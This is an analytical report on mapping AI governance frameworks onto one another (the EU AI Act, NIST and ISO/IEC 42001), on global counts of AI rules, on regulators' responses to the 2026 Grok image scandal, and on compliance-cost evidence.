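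These figures on rule-breaking all concern employees' choice of tools, which is the easiest part of a policy to survey. They do not show whether approval committees ever reject a system, whether inventories are complete, or whether a supplier's poor answer ever stops a purchase. Under the Australian template, an organisation's compliance monitor should know some of this, but the monitor reports only to the policy's owner and the governance committee.

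## Mapping one framework onto another

Vendors of policy templates and control lists often promise alignment with several frameworks. An organisation can check such a promise with a crosswalk, a table that matches the provisions of one framework to those of another. A careful crosswalk can help it see which of its documents it could reuse, but a careless one may lead it to assume that two provisions on the same subject require the same thing.

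### How to make a crosswalk

Butt, Iqbal and Iqbal (2026), in *UGAF-ITS*, mapped the EU AI Act, the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 onto one another for transport systems, such as traffic signals that use AI to detect pedestrians. They published their rules, which come down to four steps:

1. Split each framework into single requirements, each short enough to state in one sentence. They extracted 154, of which 55 came from ISO/IEC 42001, 37 from the Act and 62 from the NIST framework.
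2. Match requirements that call for the same action on the same thing, such as a dataset, a supplier or an incident.
3. Grade each match by asking whether anyone who meets one requirement will always meet the other.
4. Attach evidence by naming the document that would prove each requirement, and check whether one document could prove both.

Their grading rules are more detailed, but they amount to three grades.

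| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Full | Meeting either requirement always meets the other, and one document proves both |
| Partial | Both call for the same action, but one is stricter, each covers something the other omits, or they need separate documents |
| None | The other framework has no requirement for that action |

In one example, Butt and colleagues began with 12 provisions on training data and set aside those on unfair bias, because looking for bias is a different action from checking quality. Article 10 of the Act has the most detailed provisions on quality. A firm that meets them should also meet the ISO and NIST provisions, but a firm that meets those may not meet Article 10, so the match is partial. Article 10 also lets firms use sensitive personal data to detect bias under certain conditions. The match for this provision is graded "none" because neither of the other frameworks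 has an equivalent.

Grading a match takes judgement, even with written rules. Butt and colleagues give the risk register, a list of a system's known risks, as their example of full alignment. But elsewhere in the paper they explain that the Act is stricter about risk assessment because it requires a continuous process, which would make the match partial.

The mapping also excludes eight of the Act's requirements from the start, on subjects such as assessment bodies, market surveillance and CE marking. This is reasonable in a tool for engineers, but it makes the three frameworks look more alike, because those requirements are the least likely to have a match in a voluntary framework.

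### NIST's crosswalks

NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* page lists about a dozen tables that link its framework to other documents. NIST made some of them, and others came from Microsoft, trade and standards groups, and public bodies in Singapore, Japan and South Korea. The tables have no legal force. NIST states that listing a table does not mean that it endorses the other document or that either document fully covers the other.

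NIST staff review each submission, but their published criteria require accuracy only about the NIST side of the mapping. This may explain some slips in Microsoft's table for ISO/IEC 42001. The version NIST hosts labels the same ISO provision "AI policy" in one row and "Customers" in another, and cites the final draft of the standard instead of the published text.

A more serious problem is that the table does not show how closely the linked provisions match. It links NIST's outcome on evaluating bias to two ISO provisions on assessing a system's impact on people and on society. A firm could follow both ISO provisions by describing who might suffer discrimination, without testing the system for bias.

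The list has no table for the EU AI Act as passed. Its only comparison with the Act dates from January 2023, when the Act was still a proposal, and covers only the characteristics of trustworthy AI. A company that wants to match the NIST framework to the Act's current requirements must therefore use someone else's mapping or make its own.

#### Singapore

Singapore's AI Verify is a testing framework that combines technical tests with checks on an organisation's processes. NIST (2023) and Singapore's media regulator published the first joint table, which matches each of NIST's 19 categories to a long list of AI Verify items. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore’s AI Verify Testing Framework* describes the table as a guide to using one framework to meet the criteria of the other. That description is generous because the matches are so broad. For example,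 the table matches the category on a culture of communicating risk to all nine groups of fairness checks.

A second table, published by NIST (2025), is much more precise. It matches individual actions in the Generative AI Profile to individual AI Verify checks, and has the more modest stated purpose of helping organisations align their work with both countries' recommendations. But it still has no grades or explanations, and it lists a single accountability check against 19 NIST actions, though a company that passes the check has probably not completed all 19.

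#### Japan

The two tables that compare the NIST framework with Japan's AI Guidelines for Business include explanations, which makes them more useful. One of them, NIST's *Crosswalk 2*, compares concepts across 39 topics. On retiring an AI system, it explains that NIST emphasises shutting the system down safely, whereas the Japanese guidelines focus on telling the people concerned.

For 33 of the 39 topics, however, the table's entry is "No differences noted", which a footnote defines as no major conceptual differences. NIST's *Crosswalk 1*, on terminology, shows how much can still differ under that label. The Japanese guidelines don't define privacy, explainability or interpretability, all of which NIST defines. NIST defines accuracy as closeness to the true value, whereas the guidelines define it as working satisfactorily for the requirements. A model that wrongly rejects 8% of good borrowers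 might be accurate in the Japanese sense if the lender had decided to tolerate an error rate of up to 10%.

NIST already has a better method for recording such differences. *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan, 2024) describes it for cybersecurity and privacy. NIST's reference programme in that field has "set theory" mappings as well as simple crosswalks. The set theory mappings can record that one provision falls entirely within another or only partly overlaps with it. A company would learn much more from mappings of this kind for AI than from a list of matching numbers.

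### Three frameworks, three subjects

Even a table that carefully grades how closely provisions match can hide differences between whole frameworks. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, by the programme manager Vinod Dhiman, compares the three main frameworks on several dimensions, three of which matter most for mapping.

| | EU AI Act | NIST framework | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Binding law | Voluntary guidance without a certificate | Voluntary standard with a certificate |
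| Thing governed | An AI system, and the companies that supply or use it | The work of managing risk over a system's life | An organisation's management system |
| Idea of risk | Categories set in advance, mainly by intended purpose | Something to measure in context and reassess | The organisation's own assessment, plus the system's impact on people |

The frameworks govern different things, so a provision in one rarely corresponds to exactly one provision in another. For example, an organisation that measures bias under the NIST framework may need to turn that activity into a company-wide procedure for ISO/IEC 42001 and a record about a specific system for the Act.

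### Unified control sets

Some authors go further than a crosswalk and merge the matched requirements into a single list of controls that an organisation can work from and trace back to the sources. Butt and colleagues reduced their 154 requirements to 12 unified controls, covering areas such as data quality, human oversight and supplier checks. Where the sources differ, the control normally follows the strictest requirement that the organisation can carry out itself.

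They estimate that a transport project would need 37 documents if it followed each framework separately, but only 20 under their scheme, a saving of 46%. The saving depends on their own list of the documents that separate programmes would produce. It falls to 39% if that list has 33 documents and rises to 51% if it has 41. They tested the scheme only on four invented deployments.

The number of controls is partly a matter of choice. When the researchers merged the 154 requirements into eight controls instead of 12, none of their structural measures favoured either version. They kept 12 partly because designing human oversight and intervening in a running system happen at different times.

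Butt and colleagues' references to ISO/IEC 42001 are unreliable. They cite controls numbered A.12 to A.18, but the standard's controls run only from A.2 to A.10, as the AI Verify Foundation's *Crosswalk* (2024) shows. They also match security testing to A.10, which covers suppliers and customers. Their software found no broken links between requirements, controls and documents, but it checked only whether each item led to another, so it could not catch these mistakes. They acknowledge that no outside expert has confirmed the mapping, and they plan to have two practitioners independently classify a sample of 30 requirements. The method is still useful, but a firm preparing for an ISO audit would need to redo the ISO/IEC 42001 mapping.

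Dhiman's taxonomy covers AI in any sector and has two parts. The first has five layers, each a dimension for comparing the frameworks. For example, a bank that scores loan applicants could follow a single concern, discrimination, through all five layers.

| Layer | What it compares | Example for the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Normative purpose | What the framework is meant to protect | Applicants should not face discrimination |
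| Governance subject | Who or what it governs | The bank's policy on fairness |
| Risk logic | How to judge a risk | A method for measuring bias |
| Control architecture | What the organisation must do | Examine the training data for bias, under Article 10 |
| Evidence and assurance | How it proves what it did | A written bias evaluation |

The second part sorts the controls into eight domains: accountability; risk and impact assessment; data; transparency and records; human oversight; accuracy, robustness and security; monitoring after release; and suppliers and general-purpose models. Dhiman expects these domains to stay stable when deadlines and annexes change.

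Butt and colleagues also use eight domains, though not quite the same ones. This agreement is only weak evidence that eight is the right number, because Dhiman had read their work and cites it as evidence that the domains are stable. Dhiman built the taxonomy from documents and illustrated it with two worked examples, but has not tested it in the field. A good test would measure how much duplicated work it removes in a real company and how many gaps it finds.

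### A bank's credit-scoring system

One of Dhiman's examples is a financial institution that uses AI to score loan applicants, a high-risk use under the EU AI Act. Dhiman suggests that a single set of documents could serve ISO certification, internal governance and legal compliance. Checking ten typical documents shows how far this is true.

Suppose the bank is in the EU and builds the system for its own use, which makes it both provider and deployer. It has already prepared careful documents for the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001. In the table below, a document counts as serving all three frameworks if the bank could also use it under the Act without adding anything.

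| Document | Related NIST outcome and ISO/IEC 42001 provision | What the Act adds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory entry | Inventory of AI systems; resource documentation | Nothing to the entry itself | Serves all three |
| Risk assessment | Likelihood and size of impacts; AI risk assessment | Risks to fundamental rights; a set order for treating risks | Needs additions |
| Impact assessment | Impacts on people and society; AI system impact assessment | The questions in Article 27; notice to the authority | Needs additions |
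| Data record | Data selection and suitability; data quality and origin | Evidence that the data represent the applicants well enough | Needs additions |
| Bias test | Evaluation of bias; verification and validation | Nothing, if the bank set its metric and limit beforehand | Serves all three |
| Oversight plan | Processes for human oversight; responsible design | The five things an overseer must be able to do | Needs additions |
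| Logs | Monitoring in use; event logs | Nothing, if the system records the relevant events automatically | Serves all three |
| Supplier file | Third-party risks; suppliers | Written terms on information and technical access | Needs additions |
| Incident procedure | Identifying incidents; communicating incidents | Reports to the authority, normally within 15 days | Needs additions |
| Conformity file | None | Declaration of conformity, CE marking and EU registration | Only the Act demands it |

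Three documents serve all three frameworks, six need additions and one exists only because of the Act. These numbers are illustrative, and another reader could reasonably classify some documents differently. For instance, if the bank had tested for bias without first setting a limit, the bias test would need additions too.

Claims about overlap also need care because the same tally can support very different figures. Someone could truthfully tell the bank's directors that 90% of its documents are useful under all three frameworks, or that only 30% are ready to use under the Act.

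The six additions also involve very different amounts of work. The bank could add the 15-day deadline to its incident procedure in an afternoon. But if its training data include very few self-employed borrowers, it would have to find better data and perhaps retrain the model, because rewriting the data record wouldn't solve the problem.

A real bank would need another column for financial regulation. A&O Shearman's *EBA factsheet on implications of EU AI Act for banking and payments* (2025) reports that the European Banking Authority (EBA) compared the Act with EU laws on bank capital, consumer credit, mortgages and payments, and concluded that the Act complements them. Regulation Tomorrow's *EBA letter outcome of EBA's AI Act mapping exercise* (2025) reports that the EBA also sent the European Commission a detailed list of banking duties related to the Act's requirements for high-risk AI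 systems, including duties for which the Act offers banks no exemption or way to combine the work.

### Where a match fails

Two frameworks can cover the same subject without being legally equivalent. If an inspector asks whether the credit-scoring model's training data are representative, the bank must show the inspector the data rather than point to a row that links Article 10 to ISO/IEC 42001's data controls. Dhiman calls it a "category error" to treat a voluntary certificate as proof of compliance with a law. The Commission has ruled out ISO/IEC 42001 as a basis for a presumption of conformity.

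The frameworks also govern different things, which causes a similar problem. A bank might have an excellent data-quality policy covering all 60 of its models. An ISO auditor would look at the policy and a sample of records, but the Act applies to each high-risk system, so the bank could break the law with one badly documented model even if the other 59 complied.

A system with a low risk score can also be high-risk under the Act. Suppose the bank uses its model only for overdrafts of up to €200, and a person quickly reviews every refusal. On a scale from 1 to 5, the bank might rate the impact of a wrong refusal at 2 and the likelihood at 1, for a score of 2 out of 25. That may be a fair result under the NIST framework, but the system is still high-risk under the Act because it evaluates people's creditworthiness. Conversely, a system that chooses which customers see advertisements for expensive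 loans might do more harm, yet it would probably fall outside the Act's high-risk list.

Dhiman records the result under each framework separately, so that a low score never hides a legal duty. This seems better than averaging the results, which would produce a number with no meaning in any framework. It also seems better than applying the strictest rule everywhere. If the bank followed the Act's high-risk requirements for software that sorts its internal mail, it would spend money on documents that nobody needs.

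Crosswalks also go out of date. If NIST deletes its category on diversity, equity and inclusion, every table that cites the category will need correcting. Butt and colleagues designed their tool so that users can add or change individual requirements, but they have not measured how much work an update takes. A company that relies on a free table should at least check which version of each framework the table covers.

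### The Hiroshima reporting framework

Governments can ask companies to publish one report that readers in many countries can use, instead of matching provisions between frameworks. The G7 started the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023 and produced a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. It later asked the OECD to find a way to monitor who follows the code. According to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* page, this led to a standard questionnaire, launched in February 2025. Organisations describe how they manage risks, and the OECD publishes their answers.

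The first round produced 25 reports, and Perset and Fialho Esposito's OECD analysis covered submissions from 20 organisations. Version 2.0 followed on 28 May 2026, with separate questions for model developers, application developers and deployers. OECD (2026) reports that more than 50 organisations had pledged to complete it, including Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI. Anthropic and Google, which had pledged to take part in the first round, were not on the list at launch but may have joined since.

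The questionnaire could now suit both the bank and the company whose model the bank uses. OECD (2026) also aligned the questions with several risk-management systems to make different countries' approaches easier to combine. A bank that has already described its risk assessment for the NIST framework should be able to reuse much of that text.

The reports have limited value as evidence. Under the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, organisations attest to the accuracy of their own answers. CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* points out that the OECD does not treat a listing as an endorsement or certification. Published answers may also be vague, as many of the GovAI FactSheets were. A public report can save the bank from answering the same general questions repeatedly, but a supervisor will still want the documents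 behind it.

### Partnership on AI's map, anchors and hooks

A crosswalk compares a few documents in detail. Policymakers who deal with dozens of documents also need an overview, and Partnership on AI and Microsoft have proposed three tools to provide one. The first is the stack described earlier, which arranges instruments from abstract declarations down to technical standards.

The second tool, the map, is a grid. Its rows are the stack's layers, and its columns are subjects such as transparency, safety and accountability, taken from the OECD Principles and the NIST framework. An official who places known instruments on the map might find several laws on transparency but few standards for complying with them. The official could then support work on a standard instead of drafting another law.

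The third tool traces links between instruments. An "anchor" is a foundation for other work, and a "hook" builds on an anchor to reach another subject or layer. Tanner and colleagues give the example of the Hiroshima reporting framework, which can be an anchor for instruments on risk management and becomes a hook when someone connects it to the EU AI Act's transparency duties. A company could use such links to find related documents, but it would still need a crosswalk to learn whether their requirements match.

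Partnership on AI published the tools as an early "zero draft" for comment. Participants in the April 2026 Brookings dialogue asked for versions that stay up to date and cover regulated sectors such as health care and finance. They also warned against "anchor inflation", in which so many documents count as foundations that the label stops being useful. They thought the OECD Principles and the OECD's definition of AI came closest to a universal anchor.

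The draft's main argument is that governance can be coherent without convergence if the instruments connect well. Tanner and colleagues report that one participant in the dialogue made a related distinction. In this view, technical systems and vocabularies should be interoperable, so that organisations can exchange information and understand it the same way, but laws need only be compatible, so countries can make different policy choices. The bank could then keep its inventory in one format for every country where it lends, while each country decides whether credit scoring is high-risk.

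## What counts of rules and requirements show

Crosswalks cannot show how common a requirement is around the world. To find that out, researchers collect many laws and standards, label what each provision requires and count how often each label appears. The results depend heavily on which documents they collect and how finely they divide the requirements.

### Requirements in 84 laws

The regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert published one of the widest counts in November 2026. In it, Giardini and Deeg recorded 1,756 developments in AI policy since 2020. They also drew 935 requirements from 84 laws and regulations in 19 jurisdictions and compared them with nine international frameworks.

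The core shared requirements are to disclose information, keep documentation and assess risks. Requirements for registration, licensing, local operations and user identification have no counterpart in the international frameworks.

A firm that sells job-screening software in several countries could probably reuse much of its work on the shared core, even if each country required the results in a different form. Registration is harder to reuse. For instance, the firm must enter its software in the EU's database of high-risk systems even if it has already registered the same product elsewhere.

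International frameworks unsurprisingly leave out licences, because bodies such as the OECD do not control entry to any market. This omission does not mean that national licensing rules contradict the frameworks, but a firm could follow all nine closely and still lack permission to sell its product.

The figure of 1,756 needs more care because a "development" can be quite small. Digital Policy Alert's *35 state attorneys general sent letter to xAI regarding nonconsensual intimate images* is a database entry for a single letter, with its own timeline and the status "adopted". A total built from such entries measures how active governments have been, but it is a poor measure of how many rules a company must follow. *Exploring Known Unknowns in the AI Regulatory Landscape* similarly criticises another tracker for counting the volume of governance but not its quality.

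Counts can also mislead because "regulation" is used for different things. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025) points out that both the UK and the EU used the word for their approaches to AI, although the UK's had no legally binding requirements and the EU's came with fines. A tally that counted each once would treat a policy paper and the AI Act as equals.

### Three layers of divergence

An earlier study by the same group, *The Anatomy of AI Rules* (Giardini and Fritz, 2024), covered a smaller set of rules. Giardini and Fritz selected the 11 AI rulebooks they considered the world's most advanced, from seven jurisdictions. They broke the five OECD principles down into 74 types of requirement and labelled every rulebook with the same list, so that differences in terminology would not hide similar rules.

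They found that the rulebooks diverged on three layers:

1. Governments gave different weight to the OECD principles.
2. Governments that were implementing the same principle chose different requirements.
3. Governments that chose the same requirement differed in the details.

A companion paper, *Governments use different policy areas for each OECD AI Principle* (Fritz and Giardini, 2024), found that China and the United States emphasised the OECD principle on human rights and fairness more than the other governments did. Some governments implemented it through data protection, and others through consumer protection, such as a duty not to discriminate. Among those with rules on discrimination, some gave people a right to contest a discriminatory result, while others banned discriminatory systems.

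To comply with the right to contest, the screening firm needs someone to hear complaints from rejected applicants, whereas to comply with the ban, it has to find the bias before anyone complains.

Only three of the 74 types of requirement appeared in all seven jurisdictions: data protection, non-discrimination and the disclosure of technical documentation. More than a third appeared in only one or two. How much fragmentation these counts show depends partly on how narrowly the types are defined. Fritz and Giardini would probably have found more agreement with ten broad types, and might have found no universal requirement with a longer list. Non-discrimination, for example, appeared in all seven jurisdictions, but they also use it as an example of divergence.

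They also counted 744 uses of the 74 types across the seven jurisdictions. Counting each type only once per jurisdiction would give at most 518, so at least 226 of those uses are repeats. The total therefore cannot measure agreement, because a long rulebook that returns to the same subject several times adds more to it than a short one.

### Have the rules become more alike?

It is tempting to read the two studies as a before and after.

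| | 2024 study | 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| Texts | 11 rulebooks | 84 laws and regulations |
| Jurisdictions | 7 | 19 |
| Requirements | 74 types, used 744 times | 935 |
| Shared requirements | Data protection; non-discrimination; disclosure of technical documentation | Disclosure; documentation; risk assessment |
| Main sign of divergence | More than a third of the types appear in only one or two jurisdictions | Four kinds of requirement have no international counterpart |

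Risk assessment is in the shared core in 2026 but was not among the three universal requirements in 2024. This change may reflect convergence among governments or differences between the studies. The later study covers 12 more jurisdictions, and a requirement can belong to a common core without appearing in every country.

The two studies also seem to use different units. The 2024 study found about 68 uses of a requirement per rulebook, while the 2026 study found about 11 requirements per law. Either the later sample contains many shorter or narrower laws, or the researchers changed what they counted as one requirement. So the increase from 74 to 935 does not mean that regulation grew twelvefold.

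The running totals of policy developments are no better as a measure of convergence, because they can only rise and would rise just as quickly if every new law contradicted the last one. In mid-2024 the group had recorded more than 600 developments, though one of its two publications counted them from January 2021 and the other from January 2023.

To show convergence in Knill's sense, researchers would have to apply one list of requirements to the same jurisdictions at two dates. If three of the 74 types were universal in 2024 and ten were two years later, that would be good evidence. The existing studies show only that disclosure and documentation were common in both samples, even though the researchers chose the samples differently.

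Early AI ethics guidelines, which predate most AI law, already shared broad principles but differed in the details. Legislators have since made many of these ideas binding without removing the differences.

### Which risks the documents cover

Other studies examine which risks AI governance documents address. The largest uses AGORA, an archive of AI laws, standards and other governance documents that is run by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. Researchers from CSET and the MIT AI Risk Initiative used a language model to assess how fully each document covers each type of risk on a standard list.

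CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* first tested its method by having five language models and six human reviewers assess the same six documents. The researchers then chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 to classify more than 950 documents. An update in April 2026 raised the number to over 1,000.

| | Most covered | Least covered |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Security weaknesses and attacks; lack of capability or robustness; loss of privacy; lack of transparency | AI welfare and rights; risks from several AI systems interacting; economic and cultural devaluation of human effort; centralised power; environmental harm |
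| Sectors | Public administration; scientific research and development; national security | Accommodation and food; arts and entertainment; real estate |

The risks in the table come from the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*, and the sectors come from the pilot. The table omits "governance failure", which was among the most covered risks in the pilot, because the researchers later judged that result unusable. The model had not identified the category reliably enough. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, a newsletter summary of the update by learnbydoingwithsteven, explains that the model tended to label a document as covering governance failure if it used broad terms such as "risk management". Almost every document on AI governance uses such terms.

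The other results may have a milder form of the same problem. The MIT AI Risk Initiative warns that the model overstates the coverage of documents that use governance language. The team also chose the model using only six documents, though it would be applied to a thousand, and a systematic validation was still under way when the map was published. The researchers recommend reading the scores as broad patterns. The contrast between security and AI welfare is probably too large to be explained by these errors, but they may have changed the order of the top four risks.

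The sample is a bigger obstacle to drawing global conclusions. Most of the documents are English-language proposals from the US federal government, partly because of how the archive began. Its first public version, in July 2024, had especially thorough coverage of US federal laws and regulations from 2020 to 2023, according to *Introducing AGORA*. The map may therefore reflect the interests of members of Congress better than it reflects what governments require.

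The MIT AI Risk Initiative found that only 43% of the documents the model classified as binding law had been enacted, while 46% were defunct and the rest were still proposals. A risk can therefore look well covered because it appears in dozens of defunct bills. A map of enacted law alone, even a much smaller one, would be more useful to a company that wants to know its duties.

### Why a low score can mislead

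In *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, Franklin (2026) tried to separate mentioning a risk from acting on it by scoring 21 instruments against 29 types of risk. An instrument scored 0 if it ignored a risk, 1 if it mentioned it, 2 if it included some measures against it, and 3 if it also provided for enforcement. The average score was 0.64, and Franklin concluded that enforcement mechanisms were "nearly nonexistent".

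The scale is an improvement on counting mentions, but the average is hard to interpret. Suppose a law dealt thoroughly with six of the 29 risks, with enforcement for all six, and ignored the rest. It would score 18 ÷ 29, or 0.62, slightly below Franklin's average. A low average can reflect a law's narrow scope, as when a privacy law leaves out biological weapons. One person assigned the scores, and another reader might draw the line between a reference and a measure elsewhere.

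Franklin's finding that economic and societal risks receive almost no attention is more persuasive because the MIT and CSET researchers found much the same thing with a different method and sample. But protection can also come from outside AI law. For example, governments may deal with job losses through employment law or unemployment insurance, which neither study was designed to measure.

Lists of risks have gaps too. In 2024, the MIT AI Risk Repository, an earlier project by some of the same researchers, compared published classifications of AI risk, mostly from research papers and reports rather than rules. The average classification covered 34% of the repository's 23 types of risk, and the fullest covered about 70%. An organisation that copied its risk register from a single source would probably leave out several kinds of harm.

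### The Grok images

Counts of written rules do not show how governments behave when something goes wrong. In January 2026, many governments responded at once to Grok, a chatbot that xAI built into the social network X, after users asked it to undress people in photographs. *Regulators Are Going After Grok and X* (Jahangir, 2026) cites an estimate from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that Grok generated more than three million sexualised images in under two weeks, including more than 23,000 that appeared to depict children.

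The Herald's *Elon Musk's Grok faces global scrutiny for sexualised AI deepfakes* (2026), a list compiled by Reuters, covers reactions in 15 jurisdictions by early February. Those in Germany, Italy and Sweden were limited to warnings or public criticism. The other 12 jurisdictions opened investigations, made formal demands or blocked the service. Six of the 12 show how much the legal grounds differed.

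| Jurisdiction | Action | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Investigation of X | Digital Services Act |
| UK | Investigations by the media regulator and the privacy regulator | Online Safety Act; data-protection law |
| France | Search of X's Paris office by prosecutors | Criminal law |
| Canada | Wider privacy investigation, extended to xAI | Federal privacy law |
| India | Formal notice to X, with 72 hours to report back | Information Technology Act and its 2021 rules |
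| Indonesia | Block on access to Grok | Anti-pornography law |

None of these is specific to AI. Authorities could act within weeks because they already had powers over online content, privacy and crime. A study limited to AI statutes would omit this episode, which was probably one of the fastest international responses to an AI system so far.

The authorities shared an aim and, in at least one case, a requirement. The European Commission and Ofcom, the UK's media regulator, both set out to examine whether X had assessed the risks before it introduced the features. X might have been able to answer both with one risk assessment, but each authority ran its own investigation under its own law.

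Their demands also differed. India wanted material removed and a report on what X had done. According to Jahangir, X blocked more than 3,500 pieces of content and deleted over 600 accounts, but this did not satisfy officials. Malaysia restored access after X added safeguards. Indonesia wanted X to change the service and register as an electronic system provider. Giardini and Deeg found no international counterpart to this kind of registration requirement.

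xAI first limited image generation and editing to paying subscribers. On 14 January it restricted editing further and blocked users from generating images of people in revealing clothing "in jurisdictions where it's illegal", without naming them. Protection on that second point therefore depended on where the user was, even though the person in the photograph might live somewhere else. The EU has since banned AI systems that create such images without consent.

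Several of the regulators could coordinate through the Global Online Safety Regulators Network, which published common principles for checking users' ages that same month. But the network has no enforcement powers, and Ofcom told Jahangir that national legal frameworks and limits on sharing information affect how far its members can cooperate.

Agreement was relatively easy here because few governments would defend sexualised images of children. Regulators would find it harder to act in parallel against biased hiring software, because the harm is less visible and countries disagree about what counts as discrimination.

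Even here, the size of the response depends on how it is counted. Jahangir counted at least eight countries in late January. The Herald lists Australia as investigating, but Jahangir reports that the Australian regulator had asked X for information without opening formal proceedings. The 35 American attorneys general who signed one letter could count as 35 authorities, one country or one development.

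### One central body or several linked ones

*The Grok Nudify Controversy Is Another Example of the Need for International* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that the Grok episode shows the need for international rules. A single set of rules would at least have spared X and the authorities a dozen separate disputes about the same feature.

In the September 2026 call, governments led by Finland and Norway suggested exploring a new international institution for the most advanced models. It could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold. Komaitis counts more than 30 countries behind the call, while Buza and Yönt Gökcen (2026), in *Global Digital Policy Roundup*, count 20 governments and the European Union. The totals may differ because the EU can be counted as one signatory or as its member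 states.

*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) describes the trade-offs of centralisation. A central body could have more political weight than scattered ones, and small countries could send experts to one forum instead of several. But central bodies tend to be slow and hard to reform, and they must choose between strict rules that few countries will accept and weak rules that many will. The paper concludes that much depends on the design, and that locking in a bad central institution could be worse than fragmentation.

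Komaitis supports the call's demands for testing and incident reporting but doubts the need for a new institution. Too few organisations can test advanced models independently, so governments risk relying on AI companies for the evidence they need to regulate them. Komaitis would first build testing expertise in many places and then connect it. The model is the internet, where one body develops technical standards, regional registries manage network addresses, and no single authority controls the whole.

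The comparison with the internet is helpful for standards but weaker for enforcement. A network operator has a strong reason to follow the common protocols, because ignoring them cuts it off from everyone else. An AI developer, however, may save money and release its model sooner by skipping a safety test. Connected experts could expose this, but someone would still need the authority to stop the release.

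Kerry and colleagues, at Brookings and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), also prefer a distributed system. They want governments to expand the existing network so that more of the people affected can take part. Several of them helped write up an April 2026 dialogue where, according to Tanner and colleagues, participants warned that harmonisation can drift towards the lowest common denominator. The participants therefore wanted countries to stay free to set stricter rules and to share evidence of what works. They also wanted common definitions, benchmarks and assessment procedures, so that countries could eventually recognise each other's conformity assessments.

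The participants attributed most divergence to differences in language and infrastructure rather than goals. The 2024 count only partly supports this view. Governments did start from the same OECD principles, but a right to contest a decision and a ban on discriminatory systems are different policy choices, and a shared vocabulary would not remove that difference.

*Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, goes further and urges governments to embrace fragmentation. It describes 2025 as the year the debate moved away from the ideal of coherence between countries. This is a fair description of the politics, but even if governments accept that no global regime will arrive soon, regulators still have to decide how to handle a product that causes harm in 12 places at once.

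The two camps agree on more than their labels suggest, since the Finnish-Norwegian call also asks for common standards and independent evaluation. Their disagreement over who should act when a company or government refuses to cooperate is harder to resolve. A South Korean regulator has suggested a compromise in which the online-safety network would become a platform for joint investigations. This would work only if each member had the legal power to share evidence with the others and was willing to use it.

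## Duplicated work and what it costs

A company duplicates work when it redoes something for a second framework that it has already done for the first, such as running the same bias test again. If the second framework requires a different test, the company has more work to do but isn't repeating any. So counting rules does not show how often companies repeat work.

The evidence on duplicated work comes from surveys of organisations, estimates of compliance costs, and legal studies that compare laws. All of it is indirect, because no major study seems to have measured how many hours companies spend on repeated work.

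### Surveys of organisations

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* has some of the best figures on which frameworks organisations follow. They come from a 2025 survey that the AI Index team ran with McKinsey, a consultancy that sells advice on AI. Business leaders in several regions, though not China, chose the rules that had influenced their decisions about responsible AI. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, came first at 60%, followed by the AI Act at 43%, ISO/IEC 42001 at 36% and the NIST framework at 33%.

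With the less common answers included, the shares add up to 213%, and 12% of organisations reported no influence. The other 88% therefore named about 2.4 frameworks each on average (213 ÷ 88), so it is common to follow more than one. But a company could count the NIST framework as an influence after reading it once, so these figures do not show how much work each framework caused.

In the same survey, respondents most often named gaps in knowledge and training as a main obstacle to responsible AI (59%), followed by budgets and resources (48%) and "regulatory uncertainty" (41%). The published list has no option for overlapping rules, so respondents burdened by duplicate paperwork might have chosen budgets, regulatory uncertainty or neither. Almost nobody chose "other", which may mean that few respondents thought overlap was a main obstacle, though people often ignore that option.

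Surveys of specialists come a little closer to measuring duplication. IAPP, which sells training and certification, surveyed more than 670 people in 45 countries and territories in spring 2024. *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (Fuelle and Sentinella, 2025) reports that 22% of respondents said their organisation could not keep up with changing AI laws and guidance, and 27% said it did a poor job of integrating AI risk management with its other risk management. The second figure may be the better sign of duplication, because a company with two separate risk processes is likely to assess some systems twice. Fuelle works for Credo AI, which sells AI governance software.

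For IAPP's *Navigate* (2026), nearly 600 specialists each picked three risks from a list of 22. Of these specialists, 22% chose fragmented or siloed governance rules, compared with an average of about 14% per risk (3 ÷ 22). Fragmentation therefore worries specialists more than the average risk does, but more than three-quarters left it out of their top three. TrustArc, which sells privacy software, surveyed 1,844 privacy professionals for its *2026 Global Privacy Benchmarks Report* (2026). In that survey, 32% named unclear regulatory requirements as a challenge with AI, fewer than named rapidly changing technology or technical complexity.

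Official statistics have no such commercial interest behind them, but they don't measure duplicated work. *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, from Bulgaria's chamber of commerce (BCCI), uses 2025 data on EU enterprises with at least ten staff that had considered AI but did not use it. Of these, 53.61% cited unclear legal consequences and 52.72% cited worries about data protection. The most common reason was a lack of expertise, at 70.31%, which also ranks first in Eurostat's *The use of artificial intelligence (AI) technologies in the European Union* (2026). Because these firms do not use AI, they cannot report how much compliance work they duplicate, although fear of that duplication might be one reason they don't use it.

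The percentages also depend on which businesses are counted. Euronews (2026) reports that only 5.67% of businesses with 50 to 249 employees gave cost as a reason for not using AI. That figure is probably so low because it is a share of all businesses of that size, including those that already use AI or have never considered it.

### Where the cost estimates come from

Many of the figures in euros come from one study, done by the Brussels think tank CEPS with the consultancies ICF and Wavestone to support the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act. According to DataGuidance, the study estimated that compliance for an average AI product would cost about €30,000 a year, or roughly 17% of the investment in the product. This covers training data, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, and accuracy and robustness.

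CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021) estimates the cost of a quality management system separately, at €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up from scratch and €71,400 a year to maintain it.

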